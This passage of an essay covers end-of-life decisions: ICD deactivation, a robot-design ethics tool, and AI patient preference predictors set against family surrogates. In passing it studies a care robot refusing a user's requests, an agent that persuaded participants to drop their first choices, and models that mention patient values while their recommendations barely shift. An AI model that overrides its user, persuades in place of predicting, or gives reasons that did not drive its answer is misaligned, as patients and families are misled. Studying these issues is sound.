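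The timing is more worrying, because a third of the deactivations in Leiden took place on the last day of life and only about a quarter took place more than a month before death. Clinicians had turned off the device for 59 per cent of patients who died of cancer, but for only 45 per cent of those who died of heart failure, which tends to follow a less predictable course. In the last year of life, 173 patients, or 11 per cent, had their generator replaced, and each of those operations was a chance to ask whether the patient still wanted the shocks.

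The number of Leiden patients who received shocks as they died is unknown, because the hospital does not routinely read devices after death. A Swedish study that did read them, the only prospective one according to al Jaff and colleagues, found that 35 per cent of patients had a dangerous fast rhythm in their last hour. But 82 per cent of the study's patients had received an ICD because they had already survived such a rhythm, so the rate may be lower among patients who received theirs as a precaution. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning* reports that up to 33 per cent of patients with an active device who die non-suddenly receive shocks in their last 24 hours.

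Rates vary among studies that use a longer window. Stoevelaar, Brinkman-Stoppelenburg and colleagues (2020), in *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life*, cite a Dutch study of deceased patients in which 35 per cent had discussed deactivation and 9 per cent had received shocks in their last month. Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure*, found shocks in the last month in 14 of 51 patients, or 27 per cent. Their sample was small and all the patients had heart failure, which probably explains much of the difference.

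The Japanese study also provides the clearest real cases of the problem Millar describes. Of 39 patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, 27 still had active ICDs. Five patients received shocks after the decision not to resuscitate them. Their doctors had already made the moral decision, but nobody had turned off the devices to carry it out.

### When a setting outlives the wish behind it

A stored setting and an advance directive both apply an earlier decision to a later situation, but somebody reads a directive before acting on it. If Ruth refused a ventilator in her directive, her doctors can ask whether she had this situation in mind. An ICD detects an abnormal heart rhythm and gives a shock without anyone asking whether the setting still applies.

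Burton and colleagues describe a fictional patient, Joe, who has an active ICD and a contradictory do-not-resuscitate order that he requested years ago. While Joe has capacity, his doctor can ask him which he wants. If he has lost capacity, the order seems better evidence of his wishes, because he asked for it with resuscitation in mind, whereas the device may be on only because nobody thought to turn it off. But Burton and colleagues ask whether his earlier decisions still bind him.

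That depends partly on how often people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that only about 70 per cent of patients' end-of-life preferences remain stable over time. A 2014 systematic review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill patients than among older adults without serious illness, and that refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. If that pattern holds for ICDs, a dying patient's decision to turn off the shocks is likely to last, while her agreement to them years earlier, when she was fairly well, is a weaker guide to what she wants now.

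Some changes are harder to interpret. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems remarkably happy. He asks us to suppose that, before becoming ill, she refused treatment for any other life-threatening illness she might develop while she had dementia. Dworkin thinks her doctors should respect that refusal. He distinguishes experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether it goes well as a whole by a person's own standards. He argues that Margo can still enjoy her days but can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so her doctors should follow the view she held earlier.

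The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995, in *Dworkin on Dementia*, that this gives too much power to the earlier Margo. Many people do not plan their lives around a consistent set of values, and people who write directives often know little about what dementia will be like for them. Margo still has interests now, and continued life seems to serve them. Dresser would let those interests limit what a directive can require.

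Suppose that Margo has an ICD and once asked her doctors to turn it off if she developed dementia. Dworkin's argument favours turning it off. Dresser's seems to favour leaving it on while Margo is content and the device is not delivering shocks, but that could change quickly. Shocks are painful, and Margo would not understand why they kept happening, so after several of them her present interests might also favour turning it off. Someone who follows Dresser has to keep observing the patient, which a fixed setting cannot do. A fixed setting suits Dworkin's view better, provided that it records a considered wish and not just the default the device had when it left the clinic.

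### Millar's evaluation tool

Millar wrote the 2016 paper to give designers a practical tool for finding problems like Jane's before a device reaches patients. He sets five requirements for any such tool. Scrutiny should be proportional to the possible harm. Designers should start from the user's perspective, and should accept that people relate to robots as if they were social partners. The tool should help designers follow the code of ethics for human–robot interaction that Riek and Howard proposed in 2014, which includes informed consent. Finally, it should help them separate acceptable features from unacceptable ones.

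The tool itself is a form with twelve parts. The first three state its purpose, list the relevant principles from the code, and describe the robot. In the remaining nine, designers work through one user's experience and decide which features would be acceptable. The tenth part offers four general responses:

- (a) Designers, experts or policymakers decide how the feature behaves, and the user gets minimal information.
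- (b) They still decide, but the user gets detailed information.
- (c) The user gets detailed information and chooses the setting in consultation with experts.
- (d) The user gets detailed information and can set or override the feature without experts.

Millar fills in the form for C-bot, an imaginary care robot. Its user, Mia, is a 43-year-old alcoholic who is recovering at home from a broken pelvis and arm. She can hardly move, and after she has had several drinks, C-bot refuses to bring her any more. The table summarises his answers and applies the same parts of the form to Jane's ICD.

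| Part of the form | Mia's C-bot | Jane's ICD |
|---|---|---|
| 4. User's experience | C-bot refuses to bring Mia more alcohol | A physician refuses to turn off a dying patient's shocks |
| 5. Feature | Rules for dispensing regulated substances | A shock function that Jane cannot turn off herself |
| 6. Designers' interests | Avoiding liability and injury; some disapprove of heavy drinking | Preventing accidental, impulsive or malicious deactivation |
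| 7. Effects on the user | Frustration, possible withdrawal and less control, but fewer falls | Fear, pain and unwanted resuscitation, but protection from mistakes |
| 8. Other people's interests | Her healthcare team wants both a normal life and a safe recovery for her | Her physician objects morally; her partner may witness the shocks |
| 9. Similar human roles | Nurse or personal caregiver | Paramedic or healthcare proxy |
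| 10. Possible responses | (a) to (d) | (a) to (d) |
| 11. Technical limits | None | The device cannot assess capacity |
| 12. Acceptable design | (c) or (d), with a safeguard | (c), with no right for the clinician to refuse |

The ninth part of the form largely determines the result for Mia. A hospital nurse will refuse a patient's request if meeting it would do more harm than good, but a caregiver does not generally restrict what people do in their own homes. Millar thinks the caregiver is the better comparison, so Mia should set the limit. As a safeguard, he proposes a task as demanding as getting up to fetch a drink. If Mia fails it, C-bot may refuse to serve her, because even without her injury she would have been too drunk to reach the kitchen. Designers who preferred the comparison with a nurse could fill in the same form and reach a stricter answer. Millar accepts that results will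 vary with local customs and the people involved, and that designers still need to validate the tool in practice.

The choice of comparison matters less in Jane's case. A paramedic who knew about her do-not-resuscitate order would not shock her, and a healthcare proxy who knew her wishes would not ask for shocks. Both comparisons rule out (a) and (b). Response (d) would protect her from an obstructive physician, but it would give the same control to a delirious patient or anyone else who could reach the settings. Response (c) fits better, as long as the clinician must either carry out her decision or promptly find someone who will. She also needs a way to stop the shocks at home. In most models, a nurse can suspend them by placing a magnet over the chest until someone reprograms the device.

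The ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins have argued that a little training cannot prepare an engineer for serious ethical evaluation, and that ethicists should join design teams. Millar replies that hospitals already train other staff to handle common ethical problems and save their ethicists for difficult ones. One of his examples is a standard process for designing the on/off switches of implants. This seems a good use of the tool, because every ICD raises the same problem and the consequences are well known.

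The form requires designers to note vulnerabilities such as mental illness, but not to consider whether the user has decision-making capacity. This is a surprising gap in a tool that borrows from bioethics, since capacity is the first question in healthcare. The safeguard for Mia tests whether she could physically get another drink, not whether she can understand and weigh the risks of drinking it. Responses (c) and (d) both rely on the user being able to choose, so neither helps a patient who never chose a setting and no longer has the capacity to do so.

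## Predicting what a patient would want

If a patient left no directive and never chose a setting, somebody else has to work out what she would have wanted. This is usually a relative, who is supposed to use substituted judgment. Several research groups have proposed software that would predict the patient's choice from data. One of their main arguments is that relatives often predict it incorrectly.

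### How well relatives predict

To measure how well relatives predict a patient's wishes, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to a patient who can still make her own decisions and ask whether she would want a certain treatment. They separately ask her relative to predict her answer, and compare the two. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Across 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than others, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy.

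Some later papers describe relatives as less accurate than this. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) cite the review in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, but write that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance". Chance on a yes-or-no question is 50 per cent, so 68 per cent is well above it. Relatives do come closer to chance in some situations. Agreement ranged from about 58 to 70 per cent across scenarios, according to the summary in Pallimed's *Accuracy of surrogate decision making* (2006).

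Still, 68 per cent overstates how much relatives know about the patient. Suppose 65 of every 100 patients want CPR, and a relative who knows nothing about the patient says yes at random 65 per cent of the time. She will be right in about 55 per cent of cases (0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.545), because she and the patients both mostly say yes. Statisticians correct for this with kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that someone achieves. In this example, a relative who is right 68 per cent of the time has a kappa of (0.68 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.3. *Substituted judgment*, an older study of chronically ill elderly patients, measured both simple agreement and kappa for this reason.

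### Two kinds of predictor

David Wendler, who co-wrote the review, later proposed a patient preference predictor (PPP) with the bioethicist Annette Rid. Researchers would ask a large, representative sample of the public which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations, and record facts such as their age, gender and insurance status. An algorithm would then work out how those facts correlate with the choices. Doctors would enter an incapacitated patient's details and condition, and the PPP would estimate how likely she is to want a given treatment.

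Earp and colleagues use the example of S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a persistent vegetative state since a cardiac arrest. She made no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue. A PPP might show that most young women with her background would refuse it. Her family and doctors would weigh that finding along with everything else they knew, although in some versions of the proposal the PPP could take over part of the surrogate's role.

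But S may not be like most young women with her background. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a large language model adapted to one person. They would start with a general model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text, in this case text by or about S. They list several possible sources:

- her emails, blog posts and social media, along with medical records and transcripts of conversations with her doctors
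- her answers, while capable, to questions about treatments she might face
- her choices in games or experiments that make her trade one value against another
- what her relatives say about her after she loses capacity

Engineers could give the medical material more weight by training the model on it more times. The P4 would then predict what treatment S would want, how she would want the decision made (for example, how much say her parents should have), and how strong and certain these preferences are. Ideally, she would have agreed to this use of her data, but otherwise her surrogate could give permission. Like the PPP, the P4 would mainly aid surrogates, and Earp and colleagues hope it would relieve some of the distress of deciding alone. They would still use the PPP when there is too little data or time to build a P4.

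*Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) reports that nobody has successfully brought either kind into clinical practice, nearly two decades after the first proposals. The review attributes this more to poor design than to technical or ethical obstacles. It argues that developers have tried to build a sophisticated copy of an advance directive, with a few general preferences that do not account for the setting, the timing or the patient's relationships.

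### The Swiss test

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, the best test so far, Starke and colleagues (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether each person would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. They trained three models: one on demographic data, one on information a hospital record would probably contain, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. To avoid testing a model on people it had trained on, they divided the participants into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four.

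All three models predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did. The highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent, slightly above the 68 per cent in the 2006 review. How impressive this is depends on how many participants wanted CPR. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, analysed answers from 1,469 people in the Swiss part of the same survey and found that 65.2 per cent wanted it. If the share was similar among Starke's participants, a program that always answered yes would have been right about 65 per cent of the time, and the best model would have been right about five more times in every hundred.

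Total accuracy also does not show which patients a model gets wrong. The table shows three imaginary predictors for 100 patients, of whom 65 want CPR and 35 would refuse it.

| Predictor | Correct among the 65 who want CPR | Correct among the 35 who would refuse | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Model A | 58 | 13 | 71 |
| Model B | 45 | 26 | 71 |

Models A and B are equally accurate but would have very different effects. If doctors followed model A, they would resuscitate 22 people who did not want CPR and let 7 die who did. If they followed model B, they would resuscitate only 9 who did not want it but let 20 die who did. Similarly, a patient's partner could be less accurate than a model overall but better at recognising the minority who would refuse CPR. Predictions matter most for those patients if doctors otherwise resuscitate by default.

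The answers that the models learn to predict also have problems. Meier and colleagues asked participants how likely a 70-year-old in Switzerland is to survive to hospital discharge after CPR outside a hospital. The true figure is below 8 per cent, but only 9.3 per cent of participants chose the correct range of up to 25 per cent. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely than the others to refuse CPR, after adjustment for other differences. The survey question also offered no alternative to CPR, such as comfort care, and this may have made people more likely to accept CPR.

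A model could therefore predict survey answers perfectly and still reproduce people's mistakes about CPR. A proxy should presumably go by what the patient would choose if she understood the treatment, since informed consent requires that understanding. Survey designers could partly solve this problem by explaining the survival rates before asking the question.

### Evidence for personalised predictions

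The P4 as proposed is a language model fine-tuned on one person's writing, so Starke and colleagues' personalised model, which used survey data, did not test it. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they were still working on a detailed prototype and had not formally tested one. Their argument that the P4 could work relies partly on studies of other kinds of preference.

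Earp and colleagues put the accuracy of simulations based on interviews at about 85 per cent, a figure that comes from a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. Park's team interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a long survey of social attitudes as if it were that person. The simulations matched about 69 per cent of people's answers. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched only about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. The 85 per cent figure is 69 divided by 81.

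This is a good result, and dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since no model should have to predict people better than they predict themselves. But the division raises the score, so the simulations gave the right answer less than 85 per cent of the time. The survey was also about social attitudes, which may be easier or harder to predict than decisions about life support.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues came closer to the medical case with ACPAgent, a prototype built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In four workshops, 15 participants aged 40 or over told the agent about their daily lives, their goals for care, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each scenario, participants first decided whether they would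 want CPR. They then read the agent's recommendation and reasons, said whether they agreed, and gave feedback for the next round.

Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 per cent). But in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite, and changed their minds or at least accepted the recommendation after reading the agent's reasons. The agent matched the participant's own first choice in only 56 cases (75 per cent). A simple rule would have done almost as well, because participants tended to answer alike. Most wanted CPR in the infection scenario, and most refused it near the end of life. Giving everyone the majority's answer in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, although nobody could have known those majorities in advance.

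Agreement with an agent is weaker evidence than a blind prediction. The participants had spent the session training ACPAgent, and it addressed them directly, with reasons built from values they had just given it. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that presenting it as personalised may have increased their trust. Some of the nine may have seen that the agent's answer suited them better, but others may just have found it persuasive, and the study cannot separate the two. An unconscious patient cannot be persuaded, so for her the relevant figure is how often the agent matched participants' first choices.

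One participant, a widow, chose CPR in most of the scenarios even though she knew it rarely works. She wanted her children to know that they had tried, so that they would not feel guilty. A model with data on her age and tolerance for pain could easily predict that she would refuse CPR.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives reason for caution about language models in particular. The researchers tried to predict people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions brought little or no consistent improvement in their predictions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was about 82 per cent accurate when people had to pick a patient, and 76 per cent accurate when they could also be undecided. The examples evidently contained enough information, but the language models did not use it well. Fine-tuning might work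 better than putting examples in a prompt, and newer models might also do better.

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models two medical cases and added statements about what the patient valued, such as quality of life over length of life. Every response acknowledged these values, but the recommendations moved by an average of only about half a point to one point on a five-point scale of treatment aggressiveness. One model's recommendations did not move as expected in more than a third of the cases where they should have shifted. This was a small pilot, the models rated their own recommendations, and sometimes a patient's values should make little difference to her treatment. Still, it shows that a model's stated reasons can mention a patient's values when those values had little influence on its answer. A family reading the output of a P4 would have difficulty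 telling whether this had happened.

### Checking a prediction

Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction of her wishes is right. She may die, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. Earp and colleagues point out that this problem affects every method of deciding for her, including asking her husband, so they want to compare the methods rather than require certainty from any of them.

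The main proposed test is to ask capable people about hypothetical situations and see who or what predicts their answers best. Researchers already test relatives this way. The proposal also includes studies of patients who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could make predictions from older data, compare them with what the patients say shortly before they lose capacity, and ask again if they recover. These studies would be more realistic, because seriously ill people may answer differently from healthy people imagining an illness.

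At Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, the computer scientist Muhammad Ahmad is preparing to test models on past patients' records, which include their injuries, medical history, earlier treatment choices and demographic data. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, he can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and later says it was right. He hopes the models will eventually predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives do.

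Testing only on survivors could make the results misleading. People who received aggressive treatment are probably overrepresented among survivors, and some will be glad of it because it worked. Patients who would have refused it, and whose doctors let them die, cannot take part. A model that leaned towards treatment could therefore look more accurate at Harborview than it was.

Accuracy is also limited because people change their minds. A model trained on a patient's old emails may correctly describe who she was when she wrote them but be wrong about her now. Researchers should therefore record how old the data are and ask the same people twice, as Park's team did.

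### Are personal predictions any use?

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a P4 would be of little use even if engineers could build one. If the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, her family can read them themselves. Otherwise, the model has to rely on patterns from other people's writing, and its answer only looks personal.

Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier, Alice told a close friend in a long online conversation that she could imagine nothing worse than being in such a condition. A P4 might correctly report that she would refuse life support, but the conversation is better evidence because her family could see whom she was talking to, how recently, and whether she was serious. If Alice had never written anything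 relevant, the P4 would still give an answer, and her family could not tell that it had no basis in anything she had said.

Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Suppose Alice belonged for years to a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and often repeated its teaching. Recently she confided her doubts to a friend but hid them from her family. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to repeat the older view because it appears more often in the data. This prediction is plausible, but it is not a test result.

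She instead proposes a search tool called a patient preference retriever. It would find Alice's statements for and against treatment and show them word for word, with their dates and sources. Alice's family and doctors would decide what the statements meant. The drawback is that relatives looking for her views on ventilators might also come across private information, such as an affair or a friend's secrets.

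The retriever looks better than a P4 when the patient's record contains a clear statement. But many records contain only unclear evidence. Ruth, for example, was appalled by her husband's last weeks on a ventilator but chose a second course of chemotherapy for herself. A retriever would give her daughter both facts, which the daughter already knows, and leave her to weigh them. Marchegiani considers this a strength, since a single confident answer would hide the conflict.

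In the 2006 review, relatives who had discussed treatment with the patient predicted no better than those who had not, so more quotations may not make relatives much more accurate. They may have trouble drawing the right conclusion from the evidence, and a model could be better at that. Researchers could test this by giving the same quotations to relatives and to a model, and comparing how well each predicts the patient's own answers.

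A combined system might avoid much of the dilemma by retrieving the patient's statements, making a prediction from them, and showing the family both. When it found nothing relevant, it could label its estimate as based only on data about other people. Marchegiani notes that the simulations in Park's study used a transcript in the prompt, whereas a P4 would be fine-tuned on the patient's writing, which makes its sources very hard to trace. A combined system would be closer to Park's method, but it would still need testing for the problem Basu found, because a system can display a quotation without using it in its prediction.

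### Unequal errors

A model with good average accuracy can also predict poorly for a minority. Suppose a model predicts correctly for 75 per cent of patients in a group that makes up 90 per cent of the population, but for only 35 per cent of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 71 per cent, about the same as that of the best Swiss model, even though its predictions for the minority are less accurate than a coin toss.

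Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, explains why this could happen with do-not-resuscitate orders. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have one. A model trained on hospital records would learn this pattern, but the records do not show why it exists. Some patients may want more treatment for religious or cultural reasons. Others may distrust the hospital, or may never have had a proper conversation about the choice.

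Computer scientists have several definitions of fairness, and none solves this problem on its own. One requires the model to recommend do-not-resuscitate orders at the same rate for every group. If the groups want different things, that would impose one group's preferences on another. A second requires equal error rates, which is more promising because it compares predictions with what people want. But researchers would need reliable information about those wishes, and hospitals tend to have the poorest records for the patients most at risk.

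Ahmad also argues that wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse CPR is worse than wrongly predicting that she would want it. Nobody can correct the first error if she dies, whereas her family and doctors can often reconsider after the second. He therefore suggests penalising the first error more heavily when training the model. In the earlier table, this would favour model A over model B.

Penalising a system more heavily for withholding wanted CPR than for giving unwanted CPR is a sensible default, but it is a value judgement rather than a technical correction. Unwanted CPR can break a frail patient's ribs or leave her on a ventilator, and someone who dreads that may consider it the worse mistake. The heavier penalty would make the system favour resuscitation for everyone. Like an active ICD, it would have a default that few patients had chosen, and the designers should at least tell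 families what that default is.

### Answering for her or asking her

Software could use the same predictions earlier, while the patient can still correct them. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with two imaginary applications. A patient using the first, CareDecider, enters information about herself and signs a form naming the program as her healthcare proxy. If she later loses capacity, her doctor describes her condition and the program estimates what she would want. In the paper's example, a woman is in a coma after a car accident. She had described herself as strongly religious, and 97 per cent of other strongly religious users wanted life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances. Using this and other information, CareDecider reports with 94 per cent confidence that she would want it too.

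PrefList could use the same model, but only to choose questions. A 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission enters his medical history, and the program works out that the cancer could return and change what he wants. It asks whether his preferences would be different if he had a year to live. He says no, so it asks about one month. His doctor later sees only his answers, not the model's estimate.

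PrefList is much closer to an advance directive, because the patient makes the choice himself. Errors are also easier to catch, because he can reject a question that does not suit him. Bias could still affect it, though less visibly. If the training data came mainly from older white men, the program might ask other patients uninformative questions and fail to ask the ones that mattered to them.

PrefList also helps only people who use it in time. McElfresh and colleagues report that about 30 per cent of American adults take part in advance care planning, with especially low rates among poorer, less educated and non-white people. Someone will still have to infer everyone else's wishes, with or without software.

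Some of the commentators Earp and colleagues discuss suggest a compromise in which a P4 could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve while she still has capacity. This would give her the final word and spare her from starting with a blank form. But she might approve a draft that does not reflect her own view. In the ACPAgent workshops, the agent contradicted a participant's first choice 19 times, and the participant accepted its recommendation in nine of those cases. Software that drafts directives should therefore ask for the patient's own answer before showing her its prediction, and keep a record of both.

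## Whether an accurate prediction gives authority to decide

Suppose a P4 eventually predicts patients' wishes correctly 90 per cent of the time, while relatives are still right about 68 per cent of the time. If a healthcare proxy's only job is to report what the patient would choose, the P4 is the better proxy and Ruth's daughter should step aside. Earp and colleagues cite a similar view from Hubbard and Greenblum, who argue that AI predictors should replace the family if they are more accurate and less biased. Earp and colleagues themselves want a P4 to inform relatives, at least at first. To defend that arrangement once the P4 predicts better than relatives do, we need to explain what a proxy does besides predicting.

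### The proxy as a conduit

Millar's ideal proxy passes on the patient's decision without adding anything. *Avatars as Proxies* (Sweeney, 2023) illustrates this ideal with organ donation. If you have told your proxy that you want to donate your organs, she must say so, whatever she thinks of donation. If you never discussed it, she must use substituted judgment.

The conduit view protects patients from their relatives' preferences. If a 30-year-old is unconscious after a car crash but would recover fully with a short course of treatment, his parents may not refuse it just because they would prefer to.

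The conduit view also explains why researchers have put so much effort into measuring surrogates' accuracy. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares their studies to the "Newlywed Game", an American television quiz in which spouses guess each other's answers, and argues that they tell us little about how surrogates actually decide. Toomey (2024), in *Love and Liberalism in Surrogate Decision-Making*, asks the more basic question of why the law should have someone else make the decision a person would have made, when that decision may be a very bad one. If she were capable, we could answer that it was her choice, but an incapacitated patient is not choosing anything. The rivals to the conduit view start from this fact.

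### Judgement, interpretation and relationship

According to *Better Guidance for Surrogates*, the philosopher Daniel Brudney thinks surrogates cannot decide as the patient would and should instead consider her best interests in light of her values and past choices. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, discuss a later article in which he asks how much a hypothetical choice should count even when we know what it would be. He thinks this depends on how stable and coherent the patient's values were, how far she had endorsed them on reflection, and how committed she was to them.

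Brudney compares two Jehovah's Witnesses who would both refuse a blood transfusion. One has been devout for most of his life. The other converted recently, is not particularly devout, and has belonged to several other faiths. Under substituted judgment, neither should receive blood. Brudney would treat the first man's hypothetical refusal as close to decisive but might give the second man's relatively little weight.

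If the recent convert were awake and capable, his doctors would have to accept his refusal, even though his faith was new. Brudney's argument therefore relies on the difference between making a choice and being likely to make it. A P4 could predict that the convert would refuse, and perhaps that his commitment was weak, but somebody would still have to decide whether a weak commitment was enough reason to let him die. The danger is that doctors could use the four tests to discount the wishes of anyone whose life was less consistent than a lifelong believer's, and this is probably true of most people.

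Earp and colleagues have also moved some way from pure prediction. In their 2026 reply to critics, they accept Schwan's argument that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits a patient's values, even if she would have chosen something else. Someone with a morbid fear of needles might have refused a drip, but that is no reason to withhold one while she is unconscious. This seems right, but it makes a P4 harder to test, because matching patients' stated choices is no longer a full measure of success. Somebody must first decide which of a patient's reactions express her values and which are only fears.

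Other writers want the proxy to interpret the patient's life. In 2008, Alexia Torke, Caleb Alexander and John Lantos suggested that surrogates could use narrative techniques to focus on a patient's dignity and individuality instead of her autonomy. In 2010, Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder proposed that relatives describe the patient's values and interests and then work out the best decision with her doctors. This would suit Ruth's daughter, who could explain what music and her husband's death meant to Ruth without claiming to know which treatment she would pick. But relatives can misread a patient's life as well as her preferences, a problem reported in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*.

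A third view is that the relationship itself gives relatives a claim to decide. *The Intimate Responsibility of Surrogate Decision-Making* explains why this matters for Brudney. A patient is entitled to decide partly because she knows her own interests best, and a surrogate is entitled to decide because the surrogate knows the patient best. But the patient also has a right to decide that comes from her autonomy, and this right does not pass to the surrogate. If knowing the patient best were the surrogate's only claim, it would fail once a machine could predict the patient's choices more accurately. Defenders of the family need to show that it is valuable to have people who love the patient make the decision, even when their predictions are less accurate than a machine's.

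### How much leeway patients want to give

Patients disagree about how strictly others should follow their stated wishes. In 1992 Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how much leeway their surrogates and doctors should have to override an advance directive in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine per cent said none, 19 per cent a little, 11 per cent a lot, and 31 per cent complete leeway. A proxy that could only carry out the patient's stated wishes would suit the first group but disappoint many of the others.

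Some people seem to want their relatives involved mainly because they expect their relatives to know what they would want. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know what the patient wants.

People may still want relatives to have the last word. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey in which 78.9 per cent of 1,169 respondents supported using a predictor if a car accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2 per cent opposed it. But 54 per cent wanted their families just to receive the prediction, 18 per cent wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and only 7 per cent wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected. In a smaller study of 26 people who had already acted as surrogates, 21 favoured predictors. The five opponents thought decisions should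 depend on the patient's best interests.

### The wrong kind of reason

The best-known objection to the PPP is that it treats a patient as a member of a group. Nathaniel Sharadin compares it to a legal puzzle about statistical evidence. Suppose a blue bus kills a man, and one company owns 99 per cent of the blue buses in town. Many legal scholars think a court should not hold the company liable on that fact alone, because it does not show what the company did. John (2018), in *Messy autonomy*, is also uneasy about relying on predictors when a life is at stake. On a strong version of the objection, a proxy should use only considerations that the patient herself would have taken into account. A devout Catholic may regard her faith, but not her age, as a reason to choose a treatment, while a PPP would use both.

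E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler reply that evidence of a preference need not be a reason for it. A woman's birthplace may help predict her choice without anyone treating it as a reason to withhold care. They also argue that the bus case is different because a court starts from a presumption that the company is not liable, whereas there is no default treatment in many of the cases where a PPP would be used. To show that accuracy is what matters, they imagine a game show that pays a couple a million dollars if one of them correctly guesses all of the other's treatment choices. Most people would want their spouse to use any clue that worked.

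The distinction between evidence and reasons is sound, and relatives rely on similar clues when they think about what people like Ruth tend to want. The game show comparison is less convincing, because only the answers matter in a quiz, and the critics dispute that this is also true when deciding for a patient.

Earp and colleagues designed the P4 to use personal data partly to avoid this objection. But Marchegiani points out that the objection can apply to personal data too. If people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support, the P4 might predict a refusal from a patient's takeaway orders and viewing history. Like her age, these facts about her would not be her reasons for refusing.

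Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds Jardas and colleagues' defence of the PPP against earlier objections convincing, but objects that people may have strong preferences about how others predict their preferences. Earp and colleagues would let people decline a P4 or exclude sources such as social media. This is a good answer for anyone who has had the chance to choose, but it does not help a patient who never heard of a P4, and we cannot settle the matter by using the P4 to predict whether she would have minded.

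### Understanding and endorsement

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictors, objected that a relative can understand the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences because she has shared part of the patient's life, whereas a language model cannot.

Earp and colleagues reply that this sets a double standard. If a surrogate correctly reports what a patient recently said he wanted, without knowing why he wanted it, few people would think the surrogate had failed to respect him. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues add that the P4 has the relatively narrow role of providing information, and that knowing whether someone wants treatment can be useful even without knowing why. A P4 could also provide evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live if he couldn't communicate, and his family could judge how relevant it was.

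Their reply works when the patient's wish clearly covers the situation, but reasons matter more when it does not. Suppose Ruth had said only that she never wanted to be on a ventilator. She might accept one for three days to get over pneumonia if she feared a long death like her husband's, but she would not if she could not bear the idea of a tube in her throat. Someone who knows why she said it can tell which is the case. A P4 might be able to as well, but its stated reasons would need checking, since Basu found that models can mention a patient's values without giving them much weight.

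Critics also call digital twins parrots, because they repeat patterns in what a person wrote without endorsing any of it. This is true, but a daughter's guess about what her mother would want is not her mother's endorsement either. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two ideas of autonomy. The first is sovereignty, which means that the patient makes the decision herself. Neither software nor a relative can give her that once she has lost capacity. The second is authenticity, which means that the decision fits her preferences, and a good predictor might help with this.

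A human proxy does have an advantage if the patient appointed them. If Ruth chose her daughter as proxy while Ruth could still make her own decisions, her daughter's authority comes from that choice. A P4 does not gain that authority by predicting better, just as a well-informed neighbour would not. For the same reason, Ruth could ask her daughter to follow a P4 or, if the law allowed it, give the decision to the software. The authority would then come from her instruction, and accuracy would be one of her reasons for giving it.

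### Evidence, tie-breaker or sole decision-maker

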